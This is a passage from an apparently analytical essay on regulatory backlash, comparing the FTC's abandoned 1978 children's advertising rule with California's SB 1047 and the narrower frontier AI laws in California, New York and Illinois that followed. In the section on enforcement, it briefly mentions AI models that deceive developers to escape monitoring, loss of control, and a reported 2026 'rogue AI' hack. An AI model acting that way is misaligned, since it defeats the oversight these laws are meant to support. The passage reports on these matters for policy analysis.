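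Lawyers who studied the Act at the time thought it was milder than the fight over it had suggested. Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980), in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, concluded that the Act left the agency's basic enforcement powers unchanged and that the compromise satisfied neither side. Riegel, a lawyer for the National Association of Manufacturers who had no reason to play down a victory for business, counted only one proceeding that the Act eliminated outright.

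### Why the agency gave up the rule

The FTC closed its children's advertising proceeding in September 1981, after its staff had collected 60,000 pages of evidence and concluded that they could not write a workable rule.

The first proposal failed because young children don't watch television by themselves. A ban on advertising in programmes where at least half the audience was six or younger would have covered only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, and lowering the threshold to 30 per cent would have added no others. In a speech on the lessons of the case, Beales (2004) said that the remaining option, a 20 per cent threshold, would have reached much of weekend morning television, but four-fifths of those viewers would have been old enough to understand advertising. Weekend mornings also made up only 13 per cent of young children's viewing, so the ban would have missed most of what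 they watched.

The second proposal required a list of foods that cause tooth decay, and the worst were not always the foods usually thought of as junk food. Dried fruit and potato crisps were among the worst because they stick to the teeth. Soft drinks did less damage because they pass through the mouth quickly. Beales imagined a rule against cavities that banned advertisements for raisins but allowed them for soft drinks. The third proposal required proof that soft drink commercials shaped children's long-term attitudes to nutrition, which the staff didn't have.

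So the proposal was overbroad, and for the youngest children it was also too narrow. The staff still found that those children could not properly evaluate the advertising aimed at them, so Westen maintains that the problem was real and that the agency closed the proceeding mainly for political reasons. The vote complicates his account, because Ronald Reagan's appointees did not cast it. Three commissioners voted to end the case in 1981 and a fourth, Pertschuk, stood aside, and all four had been there when it began. MacLeod and colleagues think that political pressure gave the staff a motive to look harder at the evidence, and that the evidence then failed on its merits. This seems the most likely explanation. The staff already knew in 1978 that it would be hard to separate younger from older viewers, but treated this as a detail to settle later.

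### What happened to the other rules

MacLeod and colleagues' list of major proceedings gives a rough measure of how much the backlash affected the FTC's other rules. It covers 28 proceedings that the agency opened between 1969 and 1980. Nine of the 12 that ended before the Act produced a rule, compared with only four of the 16 that ended afterwards, not counting a fifth rule that a court struck down. The agency abandoned the children's rule and ten others, including proposals on hearing aids, mobile homes, health spas and food advertising. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because an agency tends to finish its easier rules first.

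The staff time the FTC spent on rulemaking fell just as steeply, from 89 staff-years in 1976 to 25 in 1982 and 12 in 1988, according to Walters. The FTC completed a rule on consumer credit in 1984 and did not begin an entirely new rulemaking under its 1975 power until December 2021.

Walters attributes this to the people Reagan put in charge of the agency rather than to the 1980 Act, which in his view left few lasting restrictions. Reagan's transition team wrote that the agency could carry out most of its recommendations "under existing legislative authority". James Miller, who had written the team's report, became chairman in 1981, and the staff he and his colleagues trained ran consumer protection at the agency for another two decades. Chairmen of both parties continued to treat the FTC as an enforcer of existing law. When a new majority wanted rules again in 2021, it could start without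 asking Congress for new powers, and a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies became final in 2024.

The timing of the fall in staff effort supports him. So does the spread of deregulation across the federal government, since a children's advertising rule cannot explain what happened at other agencies. But some of the FTC's retreat looks like fear of Congress. Pertschuk, still a commissioner in 1981, noted that the agency had found cigarette warnings grossly inadequate but hesitated to propose a rule requiring better ones. It had brought no new monopoly cases against farm cooperatives, although the Act permitted such cases, and had not asked either committee for permission to resume its insurance studies.

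In 1982 Congress used its new veto to block a rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose defects they knew about. The courts soon found the veto unconstitutional, but the FTC dropped the requirement on known defects when it reissued the rule in 1984. This is about the clearest example of spillover in the case, because a power that Congress created during the backlash helped defeat a rule on a different subject.

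At least one of the procedural requirements has also mattered more than Walters expected. Under the Act, a court may set aside a rule if the FTC has failed entirely to prepare the required analysis of costs and benefits. In July 2025, 45 years after the Act, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's "click to cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions as easy to end as to start, because the FTC had skipped the preliminary version of that analysis. It is doubtful that the children's rule was responsible for this loss. Pertschuk traced most of the Act's procedural reforms to the Carter administration, which had proposed them for agencies generally, so Congress might well have adopted them without the controversy over the children's rule.

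The ban on an unfairness rule for children's advertising is still law. The FTC kept its general power over unfair practices, but in December 1980 the agency itself narrowed the standard to practices that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Congress put that definition into law in 1994, when it also passed the first full authorisation of the agency since 1980.

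Congress later passed narrower protections for children. The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited commercials in children's programmes to ten and a half minutes an hour at weekends and twelve on weekdays. Congress assigned enforcement to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, rather than to the FTC, but it gave the FTC responsibility under two later laws. Under a 1992 law on premium-rate telephone lines, the FTC banned advertising these services to children under 12. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 led to a rule requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Beales points out that these rules dealt with things parents could not control themselves, such as a charge that appeared on the telephone bill after a child had phoned Santa Claus.

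The delay for children's television was therefore about twelve years, and the eventual limit applied to the amount of advertising but not to what companies could sell. Nobody knows whether a more modest proposal in 1978 would have produced such a limit sooner. The children's advertising rule never took effect, so it produced no benefits to offset whatever later rules lost.

### How much the rule's breadth was to blame

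Most of the people who have explained the backlash had a part in it. Beales was a young economist on the rulemaking and later ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. He calls the proceeding ill-conceived and "toxic to the Commission as an institution", and says it badly damaged the agency's other enforcement work. He was arguing against new calls to ban junk food advertising, and the story strongly supports that argument. His account also blames one rule for the actions of a great many industries.

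Pertschuk spreads the blame more widely and accepts a good share of it himself. He neglected the members of Congress who controlled his budget, and once vowed that they would have to break his arm before he gave up the children's proceeding. He also concedes that the FTC, in its early enthusiasm after 1975, had proposed overbroad and burdensome rules. But he says that the agency was already correcting this, and that in seven days of hearings no industry witness criticised any rule it had put into effect. He thinks even perfect tact would not have saved the agency from an "anti-regulatory tidal wave". Pertschuk had good reason to prefer an explanation that mostly blamed the political climate, but his admissions make his account more credible than most.

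There is good evidence that other industries would have attacked the FTC even without the children's rule. Funeral directors, used-car dealers, doctors and lawyers had all mobilised against it by 1977. The agency was also pursuing large antitrust cases against cereal and oil companies. According to figures Riegel cites, 53 per cent of the FTC's cases in 1977–79 involved companies with over $1 billion in sales, compared with 22 per cent at the Justice Department. By Pertschuk's account, the House bill of 1979 restricted the agency in four ways, none of which concerned advertising to children.

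The funeral rule is a useful comparison because it was narrow, by the end requiring little more than honesty and an itemised price list. The House still voted about two to one to kill it, so careful drafting did not prevent an attack. An article from early 1980 in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that the FTC had been flexible towards critics of rules like this one and had gained little from it. Yet the funeral rule survived, and the agency issued it in 1982. The public understood it, elderly people wrote to Congress about it, and the lobbyists fighting the children's rule worked to defeat the House amendment against it because they feared that the funeral directors' unpopular cause would make the whole bill fail. The funeral directors were also isolated because theirs was a small trade that bought little advertising, whereas the children's rule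 threatened the income of the broadcasters who reported on it.

Westen most regrets the design decision to put every remedy into one proceeding, which he says "flushed out and organized every potential opponent". He thinks the FTC should have pursued the remedies one at a time. He is probably right about the sugar companies and the farmers, but less convincing about the other opponents. The first proposal alone would have banned all advertising on the programmes it covered, so toy makers, cereal makers and broadcasters would have fought it anyway. It was also the hardest of the three proposals to write narrowly.

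This case had at least two of the triggers for backlash that Patashnik identifies, heavy losses and overreach. The rule's breadth probably explains the size of the coalition and the ridicule, which made it safe for members of Congress to join in. It almost certainly explains why the agency lost its unfairness power over children's advertising. It explains much less about the insurance, trademark and farm provisions, which came from industries with their own grievances. The long silence after 1984 owes more to the 1980 election. Any wider harm from breadth more likely came from the agency's whole programme, which included sixteen proceedings in sixteen months and relied on a legal theory that could reach almost any business. The cigarette companies paid to fight a rule that did not apply to them because they saw that the same theory might be used against them next.

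## The fight over California's SB 1047

The FTC dropped its children's advertising rule without proposing a narrower one, so nobody knows how opponents would have reacted to a more limited rule. California's SB 1047 is more informative because its author repeatedly narrowed the bill while the legislature debated it. If a rule's breadth causes the opposition to it, these changes should have won over some opponents.

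Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group.

### From the first text to the last

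The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in March 2024. It covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks, whatever it cost to build. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model could help someone cause mass casualties with a biological or similar weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer also had to reasonably rule out that the model could cause damage on that scale by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human.

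A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The committee expected that most developers could not make it before training. Those developers could still train their models, but they needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety plan and a "kill switch" that could stop every copy and derivative of the model on every computer. They also had to follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and standards from bodies the bill did not name. After a harm or an imminent threat, the state attorney general could seek to have the model deleted.

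The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the compute threshold and added a cost threshold of $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million, and at least 3 × 10^25 operations, on fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data. Developers had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training, publish a redacted copy and follow it;
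- be able to shut down the models they controlled;
- take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill would have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check the identity of customers buying enough computing to train a covered model. It would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

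SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, or up to 30 per cent for later violations, but only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. He could also ask a court for an injunction before anything had gone wrong. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve yearly updates to the compute thresholds.

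### Who took sides

Trade groups for the largest technology companies began opposing the bill in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. One, Chamber of Progress, told the Senate committee that the feared harms had "no basis in reality". The committee responded by quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, who both endorsed the bill.

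The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, Fortune (2024) reported. Start-ups and their investors became vocal opponents only around then. The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter signed by more than 140 start-ups, according to From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website opposing it. In an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener accused both firms of spreading falsehoods. He told Fortune that he had not realised "how toxic the division is". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August with a long legal critique. Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

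More surprisingly, the opponents included prominent California Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August and, with seven colleagues, to Governor Newsom on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, soon called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

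Elon Musk backed the bill, though he wrote that it was "a tough call", and the Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill and drew on anonymous sources among its supporters, the union's letter showed more worry about AI copying actors' voices than about catastrophe.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if Wiener made all the changes it listed. It wanted the state to require companies to have safety plans and be honest about them, but otherwise to hold companies liable after a catastrophe instead of enforcing standards beforehand. It also argued that provisions not essential to safety had caused much of the opposition.

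### The August amendments

The Assembly's appropriations committee approved an amended bill on 15 August. The news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described the concessions as an effort to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google. The changes match Anthropic's list better than anyone else's, though several also addressed investors' complaints. The table lists the main changes between the summer draft and the final text, with the critics who had asked for them or objected to the old wording.

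| Change | Critics it answered |
|---|---|
| Civil penalties replaced criminal penalties for perjury | Start-ups, Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic |
| The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing agency took over some of its powers | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Developers owed "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | Andreessen Horowitz, which found the old phrase vague, and Anthropic |
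| The state lost most of its power to fine companies before any harm | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning made someone a regulated developer only above $10 million | Anthropic, start-ups, developers of open models |
| The shutdown duty applied only to models a developer controlled | Andreessen Horowitz, developers of open models |
| Rules on uniform prices for models and computing disappeared | Anthropic |
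| Developers had to publish their safety plans | Anthropic |

Wiener did not grant all of Anthropic's requests. The company had wanted 15 days to report incidents and no identity checks on computing customers, and it got neither. The audit requirement became stricter over the summer, with audits starting in 2026 in the final text rather than in 2028, the date in an earlier California State Assembly analysis.

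### What was true in the objections

Opponents often criticised a clause after it had changed, and supporters sometimes defended wording that the bill did not yet contain.

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that determine a model's behaviour so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Critics said that the shutdown rule would make this impossible. That was a fair reading of the March text, because no company can switch off copies on other people's machines. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, dated 11 August, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the bill clearly did not require developers to be able to shut down models that had left their possession. But Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out nine days earlier that the draft made this exception only for derivatives, not for the original model. The final text made it for both.

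A milder form of the objection remained true. Developers still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with modified copies, which is harder for a company that cannot withdraw a model or monitor its use. Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo argued that the bill would push developers towards keeping their models closed, and it probably would have, at least for models near the danger line. (The final definition of a derivative looks like a drafting slip. It counted a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out cheap modifications.)

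Critics also said that the bill would burden start-ups. This worry was reasonable in March, when the text had no cost threshold and its benchmark test could eventually have caught cheap models. Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the summer draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but its other evidence was weak. It said that start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but supported this by noting that many had raised that much from investors. It also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold, but it was counting the computing used to train those models from scratch, while the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The final text would have burdened almost no start-ups. A young company rich enough to spend $100 million on the computing for one model would have had to comply, as Wiener intended.

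The most alarming claim about liability came from Y Combinator's side. Its letter, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse. Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, calls this flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*. The bill did contain a perjury clause, but perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, as Andreessen Horowitz more or less conceded. The firm argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk, and would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. That was a sensible criticism of the summer draft, and the August amendments addressed it by removing the criminal penalty.

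The underlying complaint, that developers might have to pay for other people's misuse, applied to every version of the bill. Supporters defended this liability on principle. In its July letter, Anthropic accepted that nobody should sue a laptop maker because a terrorist used its laptop, but argued that developers can train an AI model to refuse to help. In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) add that American tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so they think the amended bill mostly clarified an existing duty. The final text also excluded harms based on information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

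Several opponents thought the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves, which Wiener had deliberately designed the bill to regulate. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that rules for technology normally start to apply when a product reaches consumers. Supporters answered that regulating uses would not prevent the harms the bill targeted, because a terrorist who adapts a model will not obey California's rules on its use. Wiener also pointed out that other bills covered particular uses. The legislature had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes and automated decisions, and about 30 were still pending in August.

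Finally, opponents called the bill premature. The industry coalition told the Senate committee that the March text made training impossible, because developers had to certify a model as safe before training it but could not test it until afterward. The committee said this misread the bill, which only required developers to decide whether they could certify the model as safe. But the committee agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague", and developers could hardly have known what "all covered guidance" would include. The final text only required them to consider such guidance.

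Lofgren's version of the objection was harder to answer. She and Eshoo called AI safety "an unsolved technical challenge" without mature tests or standards. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a detailed draft in July, that the main developers had already promised the White House to test their models, and that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never act. Anthropic partly agreed with both. It said that applying its own safety policy to a first product had exposed many ambiguities, but that serious misuse might be only one to three years away. Whether to wait for better tests and standards depended, as in Clark's dilemma, on when the danger would arrive.

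### The votes, the polls and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the vote as 49 to 15, but the roll call at FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows 48 in favour. The Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, also from his office.

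Each side had a poll that supported it. Astral Codex Ten accuses opponents of using a loaded question, but gives only a parody of it, not the actual wording. It says that the two sides then agreed on a neutral description, and that Californians supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25. This figure is more credible because both sides accepted the wording. Still, few respondents can have known the bill in detail, so the poll mainly measures their reaction to a short summary.

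Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, reproduces the veto message in full. Newsom objected that by covering only the largest models, the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

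But Newsom rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. The experts he convened included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had published an article against SB 1047.

Supporters did not believe Newsom's complaint about small models. Mowshowitz recalled that a few weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone wanted a broader bill. Those are good reasons for suspicion, but the accounts of his actual motives are inference. Mowshowitz and Astral Codex Ten both suspected lobbying, and Mowshowitz also suspected presidential ambition. Astral Codex Ten named Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and who "apparently lobbied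 against the bill". It also reported speculation that Pelosi wanted to deny a victory to Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that her position had nothing to do with elections.

If Newsom meant what he wrote, he vetoed the bill partly because he thought it was too narrow. That is evidence against the idea that the bill failed because it was too broad.

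### Whether narrowing the bill reduced the opposition

The amendments clearly moved Anthropic, an important critic of the bill. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits now likely outweighed its costs, although it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which slightly overstates Anthropic's position. Musk also announced his support after the amendments, but he had worried about AI for years and might have endorsed the earlier text.

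Almost no one else changed position. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote on 19 August that Wiener had made "great improvements", but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed it two days later, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature, and in September the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) asked for a veto. As the bill became milder between May and August, votes against it in the state Senate rose from one to nine.

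Campaigning seems to have affected the votes more than the bill's wording did. The Senate passed a harsher version almost unanimously when few people outside the trade associations were paying attention, but more senators opposed a softer version after a summer of campaigning. Softening the bill further also could not have met many of the remaining objections. A company that wants Congress to regulate frontier models, for example, will oppose a state law whether its threshold is $100 million or $500 million.

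But this is an imperfect test because the amendments came late. By mid-August the start-ups had signed their letter and politicians had taken public positions that would have been awkward to reverse. Anthropic wrote in its second letter that the bill attracted so much opposition partly because its sponsors underrated the need to avoid collateral damage "until very late in the process". Kohler and Klaus similarly think the opposition was partly due to extraneous provisions in the first version, such as the perjury penalties. Both explanations fit the order in which opponents appeared. The large companies' trade groups opposed the bill from the start and would probably have fought any binding rule. The start-ups and open-model developers joined later, with complaints about perjury, shutdowns and fine-tuning. They stayed opposed after the bill was amended, but a more careful first draft might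 have kept many of them from joining.

### What the fight left behind

Most of the opposition in 2024 was aimed at this one bill, which makes it lobbying rather than backlash. The bill did not turn Newsom against AI laws in general, and he wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. As far as the record shows, SB 1047 also did not turn otherwise willing companies against regulation. Wiener noted in August that a number of the technology companies opposing it also opposed some or all of the other AI bills before the legislature.

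The bill's reputation and the arguments against it outlasted the veto. In its August letter, Anthropic had welcomed the bill's "flexible policies" and said that companies would decide the details of their own safety plans. But when it endorsed SB 53, the narrower law of 2025, it contrasted that law with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic may have had the audits in mind, but its description seems to fit the July draft better than the bill Newsom vetoed, even though it was one of the few developers that had followed every amendment. OpenAI's warning against "a patchwork of state laws" became the standard argument for federal preemption, though it would apply to any state law, however well drafted.

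It is harder to say whether the fight created lasting organisations. Andreessen Horowitz later helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules, but the firm's large financial stake in AI would have given it reason to do so even without the fight.

After the defeat, some of the bill's supporters warned that the industry had turned down the mildest deal it would ever get. Robert Wiblin asked publicly whether people worried about catastrophic risk should now join unions and other critics of AI behind one very broad bill. Astral Codex Ten called socialist magazines' coverage of the fight surprisingly fair and suggested that opposing large technology companies had made the safety movement more credible on the left. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, feared that a broad alliance of AI critics would make AI safety "just another generic left-wing cause". He proposed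 splitting the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and expected serious work on any of them to produce something sensible.

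## The narrower state laws passed after the SB 1047 veto

Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a disappointed supporter of the bill wrote on an online forum that there might be no second attempt. The supporter argued that rejected bills often vanish, and that the ones that keep coming back have a dedicated and influential interest group behind them, which AI safety lacked. The supporter also expected that other states would not copy the bill unless the same people and organisations pushed for it there, and feared that the defeat would discredit the bill's methods and leave more room for traditional laws that were burdensome and overly specific.

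Scott Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, 100 days after the veto, and Newsom signed it on the veto's first anniversary. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. So the forecast was wrong about a second attempt and mostly wrong about copying. The writer had allowed an exception for a persistent interest group, and the safety movement turned out to be one, though the writer thought it lacked one. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project helped shape the Illinois law.

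### From the veto to SB 53

SB 53 was a modest bill when the Senate passed it in May 2025. It protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, but did not require anyone to publish a safety plan. In June, the experts Newsom had convened after the veto published their final report, which emphasised transparency and reporting. On 9 July, Wiener added transparency and reporting duties to the bill. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the experts and their "trust, but verify" approach. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suggests that the report gave him the "green light". The report also made a second veto awkward, since Newsom would have had to reject his own experts' advice.

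The approach was not entirely new. In October 2024, Kohler and Klaus had used almost the same phrase to describe SB 1047 itself, and urged that later bills keep that part of it.

Newsom was the most important person to change sides. Fei-Fei Li, who had written against SB 1047, helped lead the group whose advice Wiener adopted. Anthropic and Dean Ball also backed SB 53. The Senate's final vote hardly changed, at 29 to 9 on SB 1047 and 29 to 8 on SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some seats had changed hands between the votes, but the much narrower bill evidently did not win over many senators.

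Wiener had to give up more before the bill passed. An earlier draft, summarized in Legiplex's *Artificial intelligence models*, included annual audits by independent third parties, which the final law does not require. Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees who qualify for the new whistleblower protections, as Winshell found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

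### What California kept and what it gave up

| Subject | SB 1047 as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, plus expensive fine-tuned versions | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties, and the fines, apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | The same, plus a report with each new model |
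| Duty of care | Take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | None |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the plan must describe the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
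| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but only if their job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computing, or 30 per cent for later violations, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Court orders before any harm | Available to the attorney general | None, except to protect whistleblowers |

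The largest loss was the duty of care. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued in court that a developer's precautions were not good enough. Under SB 53, each developer decides what goes in its safety plan, and the state can fine the developer for breaking the plan or lying about it. A company can therefore obey the law while following a poor plan. The opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, say that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but no later section requires it.

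SB 53's fines are also much smaller, with a maximum of $1 million. Under SB 1047, a first penalty could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest model covered. But the attorney general can seek an SB 53 fine for a missing document or a late report, whereas most of SB 1047's penalties applied only if something had gone badly wrong. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for some time before releasing it.

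### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began much closer to SB 1047. Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblymember whom an AI industry super PAC later campaigned against, introduced it in March 2025. He wanted developers to have a safety plan, get an outsider to review it, disclose major incidents and not fire employees who flagged risks. An early State Senate text required annual audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill in June. Bores's office thought existing labour law covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

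The version New York legislators passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was still a binding safety law. It barred large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

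Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with that of California's new law. A New York governor can sign a bill in exchange for the legislature's promise to amend it later, and Hochul and Bores agreed to do this. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

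The amendment, which Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed the original text and copied most of its replacement from SB 53. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. (The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lists audits among the provisions the amendment removed, but legislators had dropped the audits before the bill first passed.) New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can write further reporting rules, so the state could tighten its law without another vote in the legislature. California gave no agency a comparable power.

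### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois law uses California's definitions and the same kind of safety plan, with New York's reporting deadline and fines. It also brings back audits. The Senate's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

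TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that the Illinois bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Opponents of SB 1047 had also complained about missing standards, but this time the complaint persuaded few legislators. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

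Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but told an Illinois committee that three states with aligned laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". Copying between states had largely resolved the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise concluded that the three laws amount to a national compliance standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere.

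The audits are weaker than they sound because, as Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out, an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan. A company with an inadequate plan can pass the audit and still release something dangerous. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked compliance, but under a law that imposed a duty of care on companies.

### Compliance and enforcement by December 2026

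Only California's law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety plans and audits in the Illinois law do not become compulsory until 2028.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's technology, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why it did not apply. Developers must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They must report other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

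SB 1047 and New York's original text defined incidents more broadly. They included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, so they could have covered a near miss. New York's amendment replaced that definition with California's, which Illinois also adopted, so all three laws have the same gap.

In late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into what his office calls the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB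 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no general standard for safeguards. SB 1047's duty of care was meant to support complaints about inadequate safeguards, at least where the potential harm was large enough.

There is little other evidence on how well companies comply. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

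### Whether the fight opened the way or set a limit

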